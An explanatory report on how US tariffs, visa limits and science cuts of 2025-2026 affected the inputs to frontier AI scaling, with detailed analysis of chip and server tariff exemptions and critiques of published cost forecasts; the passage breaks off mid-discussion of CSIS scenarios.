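# US policies of 2025 that worked against faster frontier AI scaling

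## What frontier AI development needs and which 2025 policies affected it

Frontier AI scaling means building more capable leading models by using more computing power, along with the research and people needed to use it well. The second Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, set out to speed it up. It dropped rules for AI developers, eased permitting for data centers and signed a tax break for the equipment inside them. That year it also raised tariffs on most imports, charged $100,000 for many new visas for skilled foreign workers, restricted other immigration and tried to cut federal science funding. The two sets of policies had opposite effects on the same few inputs, which differ greatly in cost and replacement time.

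### Chips, power, people and ideas

Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it on specialized chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers as they go. More computing power, used well, has tended to produce a more capable model. The research group Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI data centers*, put the growth in computing power behind frontier training at about fivefold a year. xAI trained its Grok 4 model on the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training run two years later would need the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s.

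The chips come in servers, which are mounted in racks. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to chillers outside. The site also needs a substation, transformers to change the voltage, switchgear to isolate faults, and backup generators. Much of this equipment contains a lot of steel, aluminum and copper, so tariffs on metals matter to AI companies.

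Servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a typical one-gigawatt data center, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which puts the up-front cost of such a site at $38 billion. Part of the reason is that servers go out of date faster than buildings. Epoch AI's cost model counts a dollar spent on servers as 24 cents a year and a dollar spent on the building as 13 cents. On these figures, a 10% rise in server prices would add about 6% to the site's yearly cost. The estimated yearly cost depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. It is about $13 billion if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

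Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* attributes 47–67% of the development cost of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and 2–6% to energy. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so the staff share has very probably fallen. Researchers and engineers are still important because they choose the experiments, keep tens of thousands of chips working together, and find methods that get more capability out of the same hardware. Some of those methods start inside the companies and some in universities, often with federal money.

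### What takes months and what takes years

The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Reaching a full gigawatt can take longer. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Once a building has a roof, Epoch AI estimates that interior work, racks and networking take about 150 days before the first computers run. A rich company can outbid others for servers, but the industry as a whole cannot buy more chips than factories make, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

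Power equipment takes longer to arrive. In a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie from the second quarter of 2025, cited by Power Magazine, power transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and the units that connect generators to the grid took 144. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports that waits for the biggest transformers have stretched to three to five years and that some switchgear suppliers have almost nothing left to sell before 2029. Wood Mackenzie puts the wait for gas turbines at six years. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center* reports an average wait of seven years for a 100-megawatt grid connection in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market.

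Companies still finish sites in two years, partly by ordering equipment early and partly by generating their own power. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, starts on its own gas generation and connects to the grid later. A developer with no turbines or transformers on order has fewer ways to avoid delays.

A company can hire a researcher from a rival in weeks, but the total supply of researchers grows slowly because a US doctorate in computer science usually takes five or six years. Recruits from abroad can increase the supply sooner if they can get visas. New methods arrive unpredictably, and ending a grant in 2025 may prevent a result that nobody would have used until 2030. A restriction on servers could therefore slow development within months, while a cut to science funding could affect later models without affecting those of 2026.

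### The measures and their dates

*Presidential 2025 Tariff Actions* (Hammond and Burkhart, 2026) gives a timeline of the tariffs, compiled at the Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress. The first table combines those dates with the restrictions on energy, immigration and science. NSF is the National Science Foundation, a main federal funder of university computer science. Indirect costs are the part of a research grant that pays for buildings, equipment and administration.

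| Input | Measure that pushed against it | Dates (2025 unless stated) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Emergency (IEEPA) tariffs on China, Canada and Mexico | China from February 4; Canada and Mexico from March 4 |
| | Emergency (IEEPA) tariffs on most other countries and China | 10% from April 5; 10–41% by country from August 7; exclusion for many chips and electronics on April 11 |
| | Section 232 investigation of chips | Opened April 1; narrow 25% tariff in January 2026, with an exemption for US data centers |
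| | Section 301 finding against China's chip policies | December; no added duty before June 2027 |
| Buildings and power | Section 232 tariff on steel and aluminum | 25% from March 12; 50% from June 4 for most countries |
| | Section 232 tariff on copper products | 50% from August 1 |
| | Halt to new federal wind approvals; extra federal review of wind and solar | January 20; July 15 |
| Researchers and engineers | Pause in new student visa interviews | May 27 to June 18 |
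| | Full or partial entry bans on nationals of 19 countries | June 9 |
| | $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, the main US work visa for skilled foreign employees | September 21 |
| New methods | Cancellation of NSF grants | From April 18 |
| | Proposal to cut the NSF budget by more than half | May 2 |
| | 15% cap on indirect costs in new NSF grants | May 5 |

The measures meant to help fell mostly on buildings, power and the rules for developers.

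| Input | Measure meant to help | Date in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and research spending | Immediate expensing: companies deduct the full cost of equipment or domestic research in the year they spend it | July 4 |
| Buildings and power | Orders to speed up nuclear licensing | May 23 |
| | Order to speed up federal permits for data centers | July 23 |
| | Energy Department request for faster grid connections for large users | October 23 |
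| New methods | Genesis Mission, which opens federal laboratories' data and computers to AI research | November 24 |
| Rules for developers | Repeal of President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety | January 20 |
| | AI Action Plan, a list of federal steps to speed up AI | July 23 |
| | Order to challenge state AI laws | December 11 |

The first table lists the April 11 chip exclusion because it only limited a new tariff. Importers had not paid that tariff in 2024, so the exclusion left them no better off than they were that year. Some entries had little effect by themselves, such as the NSF budget cut, which was a request to Congress, the body that decides the budget.

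### Who pays a tariff

The company that imports a shipment into the United States pays customs a duty, which is a percentage of the shipment's value, at the rate in force when the goods arrive. An importer who ordered a transformer in 2024 and receives it in 2026 therefore pays the 2026 rate. Who ultimately bears the cost depends on bargaining. The foreign seller may cut the price, or the importer may pass the duty on to a cloud company, which may pass it on to an AI developer.

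A tariff raises the buyer's costs, but it causes delay only if the buyer responds by ordering less, ordering later or looking for another supplier. Morgan Lewis' *The Impact of US Tariffs and Trade Policy on Data Centers* suggested in spring 2025 that large firms pursuing an AI breakthrough might accept the extra cost, while companies looking for cheaper options could find it a real obstacle.

Because of exemptions, importers can owe much less than the published tariff rate implies. The effective tariff rate is the duties owed after exemptions, divided by the value of all the imports. For example, a company that imports $80 million of exempt servers and $20 million of power equipment with a 25% tariff owes $5 million, an effective rate of 5%. If the servers also carried the 25% tariff, it would owe $25 million. If the company also spends $100 million on land, American labor and domestic materials,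 the $5 million adds 2.5% to the project's total cost.

Azzimonti and Wyckoff (2025), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, calculated in *Tariff Update* that the average effective US tariff rate was 2.3% at the start of 2025, 27.5% after the April 9 announcement and about 17% by June. They held the mix of imports at its 2024 pattern, so these rates assume that nobody changed suppliers. The rate on data center equipment would need a separate calculation. American Action Forum's *Tariff Exemptions* (2026) estimates that about 38% of imports, including chips, were exempt from the emergency tariffs.

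The effective rate also leaves out indirect costs to domestic producers, such as the higher price a US transformer factory pays for steel. The two measures can differ widely. For farming, Azzimonti and Wyckoff found an effective rate of around 30% but estimated a cost increase of less than 2%, because farms rely mostly on domestic inputs.

### Three tariff powers

The law behind a tariff determines how quickly a president can impose it and how well it stands up in court. The fastest route in 2025 was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives the president powers over foreign transactions after he declares an emergency. President Trump used it to impose country-by-country tariffs, and in April 2025 he raised one tariff rate on Chinese goods from 34% to 125% in two days. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorize tariffs (Congressional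 Research Service, *Congressional and Presidential Authority to Impose Import Tariffs*, 2026), and the president then ended the IEEPA tariffs.

Tariffs under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 apply to specific types of product. The Commerce Department has up to 270 days to report on whether imports of a product threaten national security. If it finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide on a response and 15 more to carry it out. The law sets no maximum rate and no end date. It lets the president add derivative products, which are finished goods that face the tariff because of the metal or chips they contain. The chip investigation took 289 days from its start to the first tariff, by the American Action Forum's count. The Supreme Court's ruling left the Section 232 tariffs in place.

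Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 authorizes tariffs in response to a foreign country's trade practices. The US Trade Representative (USTR) investigates, consults the foreign government and hears interested parties before imposing a tariff. The law sets no maximum rate, but the tariffs lapse after four years unless a petitioner or an industry that benefits asks to keep them. Many Chinese goods have carried Section 301 tariffs since 2018.

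After losing the use of IEEPA for tariffs, the administration rebuilt its general tariffs on other laws. It began with a 10% surcharge under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which has a 150-day limit. When the surcharge expired in July 2026, USTR used Section 301 to set tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on imports from 60 economies, according to the *Trump 2.0 Tariff Tracker* (2026) from PPAI, a trade association for promotional products. In November 2026, USTR (2026) found that excess factory capacity in 14 economies burdened US commerce. According to Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026), the duties USTR proposed in response range from 15% to 35% and could cover about three-fifths of US imports, including goods from China, the European Union and Taiwan.

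### Compared with what

Estimating a policy's effect requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without it. One option is to assume that the policies of 2024 continued. This baseline includes some tariffs and data center growth, since many Chinese goods and some foreign steel and aluminum already faced tariffs, and companies were already building large data centers. Comparing against it counts both the administration's measures that helped and those that hurt, so the result is the administration's net effect.

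The other possible baseline keeps the 2025 program's tax break and faster permits but removes its tariffs, visa restrictions and science cuts. Comparing actual policy with this baseline measures how much speed the administration gave up, and the result can have the opposite sign from the first comparison. Suppose the helpful measures brought a model forward by three months and the restrictive ones delayed it by one. The administration then sped the model up by two months compared with 2024 policies, but slowed it by one month compared with its own program without the restrictions.

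The second baseline assumes that parts of the program could have been dropped without affecting the rest, which is debatable. The administration offered tariff relief to chip companies that promised to build in the United States, so without the tariffs it might have secured fewer of those promises.

The speed at which the leading models improve is also a separate matter from how far the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A tariff that delayed American sites by a few months would slow the frontier but probably leave most of such a gap in place. Sales of advanced chips to Chinese developers could narrow the US lead without slowing any American lab. When a researcher leaves California for Beijing, the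 frontier may slow a little, and the lead shrinks because the US loses the researcher's work and China gains it.

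## Tariffs on chips, servers and chipmaking equipment, and the exemptions

Servers are the largest cost of an AI data center, and the United States imports them mainly from Taiwan and Mexico. Between April 2025 and December 2026, the administration announced, threatened or drafted several tariffs that could have made servers much more expensive. The broad tariffs of 2025 and the chip tariff of January 2026 ended up exempting most servers for US data centers, but officials called the 2025 exemption temporary and put the 2026 one under review.

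### The April 2025 tariffs and the exemption for computers

On April 2, 2025, President Trump used his emergency powers under IEEPA to announce a tariff of at least 10% on goods from most countries. The announced rate was 32% for Taiwan, 36% for Thailand and 46% for Vietnam, all of which assemble computers for American buyers. The 10% tariff took effect on April 5. The higher rates took effect on April 9, and the president suspended them the same day for every country except China.

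The order exempted semiconductors from the start, but customs officers classify a chip inside a server as part of a computer. As the economics writer Joseph Politano noted in Apricitas' *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*, most AI chips from Taiwan are shipped inside computers. The exemption for chips therefore did little for data centers. On April 11 the president extended it to computers, computer parts, network equipment, solid-state drives and chipmaking equipment. He backdated the change to April 5, so importers could recover the duties they had paid in the first week.

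After that, importers owed no duty under the April 2 tariffs on servers from Taiwan, even when the president set Taiwan's general rate at 20% in August. They did owe duty on servers from China, because a separate 20% emergency tariff on Chinese goods, which the president had tied to fentanyl trafficking, had no exemption for electronics. China was the only source whose computer shipments to the United States fell in 2025, according to Apricitas. American companies could buy from Taiwan, Mexico, Vietnam or Thailand instead, so this tariff probably shifted orders between countries more than it reduced them.

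### Servers from Mexico

A 25% emergency tariff on Mexican goods began on March 4, 2025. Three days later the president exempted goods that met the terms of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. He presented the exemption as a pause of about a month, but it was still in force in the autumn. The April 2 tariffs did not apply to Mexico. A server assembled in Mexico therefore entered tariff-free if it met the agreement's rules of origin, which set how much production must happen in North America.

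This mattered because Mexico is one of the two largest suppliers. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members would pay a server tariff, examined the customs data in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026). The number of computer processing units imported from Mexico fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. In the first eight months of 2026, the number fell another 24% from a year earlier, and the value more than doubled.

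CCIA concluded that servers had become more expensive and that Mexico was not sending more of them. However, a "unit" in customs data can be a simple server or a much more powerful one, so the count can fall even as the total computing power imported rises sharply. The figures do show that tariffs had not stopped server imports from Mexico by August 2026.

### The threat of a 100% chip tariff

In April 2025, officials said a separate chip tariff would soon replace the exemption, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expected it "in a month or two". On August 6, President Trump said he would put a tariff of about 100% on chips but exempt companies building factories in the United States. He then said he would sign it within two weeks, but that date also passed without a tariff.

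Apricitas described two tariff designs under discussion that autumn. The first was a very high tariff that exempted companies investing in the United States, perhaps letting them import one chip for each chip they promised to make there. This might have cost AI developers little, since TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, was already building factories in Arizona. The second would have taxed products on the value of the chips inside them. At a 25% rate, the tariff on a $4 million server rack containing $3 million of chips would have been $750,000. Importers would have needed a price for every chip in every product, and customs officers would have had to check those prices.

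A threatened tariff gives buyers a reason to import early, and companies did not wait in 2025. Imports of large computer systems from Taiwan nearly quintupled between the start of the year and the autumn. Apricitas attributed the increase to companies rushing to bring in as many as they could, but some of it would have happened anyway because Nvidia was also shipping its new Blackwell servers in large numbers for the first time that year.

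### The 25% chip tariff of January 2026

President Trump signed a much narrower tariff under Section 232 on January 14, 2026. Proclamation 11002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), put a 25% duty on certain advanced chips and on computers and parts that contain them. It took effect the next day.

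A product owes the duty only if it contains a logic chip that fits one of two descriptions. Both use a score called total processing performance: the trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The other test is memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its memory. The two taxed ranges are:

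- a score between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second;
- a score between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

The next table applies these ranges to four well-known chips, using the manufacturers' published specifications.

| Chip | Approximate score | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within a taxed range? |
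|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 15,800 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 (2024) | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X (2024) | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (2024–25) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The B200 and Nvidia's later chips are too fast to fall within either range, so a company building a new frontier data center with them would owe no duty even without the proclamation's exemption for data centers.

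The ranges make more sense given President Trump's announcement in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the money. The Commerce Department's export rule of January 2026 then required independent testing in the United States before such chips went to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips pass through US customs on their way to testing, and the importer pays 25%. Importers can normally reclaim most of the duty on goods they re-export, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules this out.

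*President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, by the law firm White & Case, describes the taxed goods as those "not intended for use in the United States". The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the administration collected its share as an import duty. The tariff mainly makes H200s more expensive for Chinese developers or less profitable for Nvidia, and has little effect on how fast American companies can build larger models.

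### The exemptions and the 100-megawatt condition

Chips within the taxed ranges are exempt from the tariff if they are imported for one of seven uses in the United States: data centers, repairs and replacements, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, civilian industry, or the public sector. The Commerce Secretary can exempt other uses that he thinks strengthen the domestic supply chain.

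The data center exemption has a minimum size, which early summaries often left out. The annex in the Federal Register defines a US data center as a facility that needs "greater than 100 megawatts (MW) of new load" for training or running AI, for simulation or for generating synthetic data. Each 72-chip rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts can power at most about 1,000 racks, or 72,000 chips. The leading developers' training sites are well above the minimum, and some are ten times that size.

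Smaller facilities have to rely on another exemption. A university computing cluster could use the research exemption, and a startup qualifies for the startup exemption if it meets a securities law definition that excludes companies with more than about $1.2 billion in annual revenue. That leaves a fairly small group that might pay the duty, such as an established cloud company putting H200s into a 20-megawatt building to serve customers. It is also unclear whether the word "new" excludes companies that replace old chips in an existing building without using more power, although the exemption for replacements may cover them. CCIA asked the administration to drop the size limit, but this would do very little for frontier AI as long as the duty covers only the H200 and similar chips.

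### What AI hardware paid

Customs records show what a product is but not who will use it. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis staff report, Waugh (2026) therefore used a language model to identify which product codes in US trade data cover goods used to build and operate AI infrastructure. These goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Their value had grown by 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for all other imports.

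Waugh found that exemptions for particular products shielded much of the trade in these goods from tariffs. But transformers, batteries and switches, which data centers also need, still faced substantial tariffs in autumn 2025, according to Apricitas.

Waugh could not fully separate AI purchases from other purchases. One product code can cover transformers for both data centers and hospitals, and a computer in the AI group may run a bank's payroll. The study therefore describes the kinds of goods AI companies buy, and the mix varies by company. A developer that spent nearly all its money on exempt servers would have paid a lower average rate than one that mostly bought power equipment.

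To estimate roughly how long a tariff might delay scaling, suppose a developer spent a fixed budget entirely on imported equipment and paid an average duty of 5%. It could buy about 5% less hardware. Since the computing power behind frontier training has been growing about fivefold a year, ordinary growth would make up the difference in about 11 days. With an average duty of 10%, it would take about 22 days. The real delay at either rate would probably be shorter, because developers also spend money on land and American labor. But the calculation accounts only for higher costs. The delay could be much longer if a tariff led a supplier to stop shipping a part that a site needed in order to open.

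By Politano's count in Apricitas, the exemption covered $34 billion of computers and parts a month in autumn 2025, more than any other. He estimated that without it, importers would have owed about $8.9 billion more between April and that autumn at the 10% baseline rate, or about $19.2 billion more at the country rates then in force. Both figures assume that companies would have bought just as much if they had paid the tariff. He also argued that the AI boom would have been impossible if technology companies had paid the same tariffs as carmakers and homebuilders. That seems too strong, given that duties of this size were small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars the companies were investing each year.

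Imports kept growing after the January 2026 tariff. The United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, and importers paid the 25% duty on almost none of them, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. That is about $286 billion a year, compared with the roughly $235 billion a year that Apricitas had estimated for large computers the previous autumn, though the two categories may not match exactly. Prices rose over the same period, so these values overstate the growth in the number of machines. They also can't be used to determine how many more servers companies would have bought without any tariffs. Waugh found that AI-related imports began to grow faster than other imports in early 2024, well before the tariffs.

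### What the Supreme Court changed

The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the IEEPA tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in February 2026. IEEPA allows the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency, but the majority held that this does not include taxing them.

The ruling changed very little for most AI servers, because they had been exempt from the April 2 tariffs for ten months. It did remove the emergency tariffs on Chinese electronics and on Mexican goods that did not meet the USMCA's terms. The largest savings were probably on equipment that had never been exempt, such as fans, batteries and power supplies. The chip tariff survived because it rests on Section 232 and not on IEEPA, according to *The Continued Utilization of Tariffs to Control the Semiconductor Industry*, a law firm analysis on JD Supra.

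The ruling also made the April 2025 exemption useless, because that exemption had freed computers only from tariffs that no longer existed. Each replacement tariff needed a new list of exempt goods. The administration started on replacements at once. On March 11, 2026, less than three weeks after the ruling, USTR opened investigations into 16 economies over excess factory capacity, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *USTR Launches Broad Section 301 Investigations Regarding Excess Capacity in Manufacturing Sectors*.

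The slower procedure of Section 301 helped importers by giving them months to bring in equipment or argue for an exemption. Chip importers have less protection, because the Commerce Department has already finished its Section 232 investigation and the president can broaden the chip tariff without a new one.

### Phase two and the Section 301 cases in December 2026

In early December 2026 five actions could affect the price of imported servers and chips.

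| Tariff | Status | Treatment of AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Section 232 chip tariff | In effect at 25% since January 15, 2026 | Exempt for US data centers above 100 megawatts |
| Phase two of the chip tariff | In development; no rate or start date | Data center exemption under review |
| Section 301, forced labor, 60 economies | In effect at 10–12.5% since July 24, 2026 | Covers only certain goods from Taiwan |
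| Section 301, excess capacity, 14 economies | Draft rates of 15–35% before any trade deals | Servers and chips from Taiwan exempt in the draft |
| Section 301, Chinese chip policies | Finding made in December 2025 | No added duty before June 2027 |

Phase two, a broader chip tariff, would have the largest effect. In his December 2025 report, the Commerce Secretary recommended imposing it at a "significant" rate once trade negotiations had finished. Companies that invest in American chip production would get lower rates through an offset program. The proclamation also allows for tariffs on derivative products, which could include whole servers containing any kind of chip. A 25% duty on all the processing units imported in the first half of 2026 would have come to about $36 billion.

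The proclamation also required the Secretary to report on the market for data center chips by July 1, 2026, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. The administration had published neither that report nor any details of the offset program by late August, according to The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). That month Politico reported that officials were considering tariffs on laptops, game consoles and servers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* added that officials might drop the data center exemption.

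Lutnick was more reassuring on September 2, telling an interviewer that the policy would be "targeted" and "thoughtful" and that companies producing in the United States would not pay the tariffs (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). In late October, CCIA still described the exemption as under review.

A trade deal that the Commerce Department announced in January 2026 promises Taiwanese companies better treatment under Section 232 if they expand production in the United States (Mondaq, *Trump administration adopts a dual track approach*). Under the department's terms, a company can import up to 2.5 times a US chip factory's planned output free of Section 232 duties while it builds the factory. This would help TSMC most. How much it would help companies that assemble servers around TSMC's chips depends on rules that the administration has not written.

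The forced-labor tariffs are already in effect. USTR imposed them on economies that it said had failed to ban goods made with forced labor or enforce such a ban. Hsiao (2026), in *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs*, expected them to affect Asia's electronics exporters along with its textile makers. Taiwan's rate is 10% but applies only to "certain goods", according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026).

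The excess-capacity tariffs that USTR drafted in November 2026 are still proposals. The draft rates are 15% for Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, 18% for Thailand and Malaysia, and 35% for Vietnam, or 20% if Vietnam reaches a trade deal. The rate for China is 20%, which would bring the total tariff on some Chinese products above 40%, according to VOA Chinese's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026). USTR is taking written comments until January 5, 2027, and has set no date for a decision. It has not yet ruled on Mexico, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). That ruling matters because Mexico and Taiwan together account for about half of US trade in AI-related goods.

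The draft for Taiwan has an unusually detailed list of exemptions. The Taiwanese journalist 羅 (2026) compared its product codes in *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*. Servers, processing units, storage, network equipment and chips are exempt, but power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers are exempt only if they are for civil aircraft. An AI server with fans and power supplies installed would enter duty-free, while the same parts shipped separately to a factory in Texas would face a 15% tariff, or up to 25% under a backup option in the draft. USTR would in effect reward companies for assembling servers abroad, although the administration says it wants the opposite. The hearings begin on January 25, 2027, and suppliers can still ask for changes.

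This leaves companies planning sites for 2027 and 2028 unsure what their servers will cost. They can import early, add tariff terms to contracts or wait. Import figures for early 2026 don't suggest that many were waiting, but those figures reflect orders companies placed months before Politico's August report.

### Chipmaking equipment

A modern chip factory contains hundreds of specialized machines. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light, and others etch the patterns into the surface or add thin layers of material. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all of the most advanced lithography machines. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make many of the other machines, partly in Asia.

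The April 11 exemption freed chipmaking equipment, along with computers, from the April 2 tariffs. In the chip investigation, the Commerce Secretary found that the United States makes too few of some chipmaking machines, including advanced lithography and etching tools, and that imports of chipmaking equipment threaten national security. However, the tariff in the annex to Proclamation 11002 covers only computers and computer parts with chips in the two performance ranges, so it does not apply to chipmaking equipment. The president reserved the right to put "significant" tariffs on this equipment later, so phase two could include it.

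A US tariff on chipmaking machines would apply only to those entering the United States, and most AI chips are made in Taiwan. TSMC can import an ASML machine into Taiwan without paying US duty, so the direct cost would fall on factories in Arizona, Texas and other states. If a $20 billion American factory contained $14 billion of machines, half of them imported, a 25% tariff would add $1.75 billion, or about 9%, to the cost of the factory. Factories in Taiwan could bear some of the cost indirectly if American toolmakers paid more for imported parts and raised their prices.

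The effect on chip supply would also take years. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. If a tariff in 2027 led a company to cancel a similar factory, the loss of supply would begin around 2030 or later. A tariff could reduce supply sooner, within a year or two, if it stopped a company from adding machines to a building it already had.

According to the proclamation, the United States fully manufactures about 10% of its chips. The Next Web argued that domestic supply could not arrive before the data centers now under construction need their chips. A tariff on servers would therefore raise developers' costs for several years before any new American factory could replace the imports, and a tariff on chipmaking equipment would make that factory more expensive to build.

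## Forecasts of what a broad chip tariff would cost

Published estimates of the yearly cost of a broad 25% chip tariff range from about $4 billion to $180 billion. American Action Forum's *A Semi-semiconductor Tariff* gives the low figure, which counts what businesses and consumers would pay after exemptions. CCIA's high figure, from October 2026, counts the investment the United States would lose if there were no exemptions. The terms of phase two are undecided, so the actual cost could still be close to either figure.

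### How a tariff raises construction costs

Forecasters multiply four numbers: the tariff rate, the share of data center spending that goes to computing equipment, the share of that equipment that is imported, and the share of the duty that sellers pass on to buyers. If sellers cut their prices enough to absorb half the duty, the last number is 50%.

CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), published in June, explained the method. CCIA based equipment's 78% share of data center costs on a market research firm's breakdown of 2024 spending, in which servers made up 61%, networking 10% and storage 6.5%. It assumed that 80% of the equipment is imported, the midpoint of a World Trade Organization range of 70% to 90%, and that sellers would pass on nearly all of the duty. A 25% tariff would then raise the cost of a data center by 25% × 78%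 × 80% × 100%, or 15.6%. The October update has the same result.

The estimated cost increase changes only modestly with the import share, which The Next Web argued matters most in this calculation. The two ends of the World Trade Organization's range give increases of 13.7% and 17.6%. The 80% figure used here may be low, since CCIA also cites census figures showing that the United States imports more than 95% of its servers. Changing the equipment share also has little effect. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimated that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, which would lower the cost increase to 13.3%.

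The share of the tariff that sellers would pass on to buyers is harder to know. Nvidia's gross margin was 75% in its 2025 fiscal year, so it could absorb part of a tariff, but it has little reason to while customers in other countries would buy the same chips at full price. If sellers absorbed a fifth of the duty, the cost of a data center would rise by 12.5%.

### From 15.6% to $900 billion

CCIA's June analysis started with a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that US data center investment would total $2.7 trillion from 2025 to 2030. CCIA subtracted a sixth to exclude 2025, leaving $2.25 trillion. If companies build everything they planned, a 15.6% cost increase from the tariff would add $351 billion, or about $70 billion a year.

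The headline figure of $90 billion a year measures investment that companies would cancel, move abroad or delay past 2030. CCIA divided investors into three groups and assumed a different response from each.

| Investors | Share of planned spending | Share of the group's spending lost | Share of all spending lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies using their own cash | 60% | 10% | 6% |
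| Data center developers and AI cloud companies that rely on debt | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Other companies and rented facilities | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 20% |

A loss of 20% of $2.25 trillion is $450 billion over five years. In October, CCIA moved the period to 2027–2031 and used a larger spending forecast, which doubled the loss to $900 billion. If it kept the 20% share, the new forecast must be about $4.5 trillion, and the estimate doubled because companies now plan to build more, not because CCIA assumed a harsher tariff. That forecast is not unusually high, since Van Nieuwerburgh projected $10.3 trillion of US investment from 2025 to 2032.

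The 20% response is the weakest part of the model. It implies that a 1% rise in cost reduces investment by about 1.3%, which is plausible as an average. *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (Long and Ostertag, 2026) cites the same ratio from research on demand for computers and communications equipment, and uses a slightly lower one, 1.15, in its own forecast. However, that research covers ordinary buyers, and companies competing to build the best AI model may care less about price.

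Most of the loss comes from the companies that rely on debt. CCIA justified these companies' 40% response by noting that their shareholders typically expect to earn 11% to 19% a year, and argued that a 15.6% cost increase would use up roughly the whole margin. That argument compares a one-time cost with a yearly return. Suppose a $100 million project has $70 million of debt at 8% interest and $30 million from shareholders, who earn 15% a year. If the cost rises by 15.6% and the project's income and proportion of debt stay the same, the shareholders' return falls to about 10.5%, provided the income continues indefinitely. If the equipment has to pay for itself within five years, the shareholders lose money, so CCIA's argument is much stronger for servers than for buildings.

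CCIA also assumes that developers can't raise their own prices. It expects chip sellers to pass on the whole duty and data center developers to absorb it, even though its October update says computing equipment is in short supply. Developers could probably charge their customers more while the shortage lasts.

The 60% share for companies using their own cash may already be too high. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that in 2026, capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will probably exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. If the self-funded share fell to 40% and the debt-reliant share rose to 50%, CCIA's method would put 26% of investment at risk.

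The loss of US investment overstates how much computing power frontier AI developers would lose. A data center campus that moves from Texas to Canada counts as a full loss in CCIA's model, but an American developer can still train AI models there.

### Recalculating the CSIS scenarios

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used the same $2.7 trillion projection but counted only the chips. Its paper *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* attributes about 54% of data center spending to chips (45% in servers and 9% in storage). CSIS examined tariffs of 25%, 50% and 100% under four sets of exemptions.

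CSIS's worst case is a 100% tariff on all chips and the products that contain them, which it says would add $1.44 trillion to the $2.7 trillion cost of the buildout. That 53.3% increase is almost exactly the share of the cost that CSIS attributes to chips. The estimate is therefore consistent with a tariff on every chip, although CSIS states that only 60% of the chips are imported. If the tariff applied only to imported chips, the added cost would fall to $864 billion, or 32%.

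The scenario that exempts Taiwan has a similar problem. CSIS subtracts Taiwan's 44.2% from the 60% and concludes that the tariff would apply to 15.8% of data center chips. A 100% tariff on 15.8% of the chips should raise the total chip bill by 15.8%, but CSIS reports an increase of 31.6%, twice as much.

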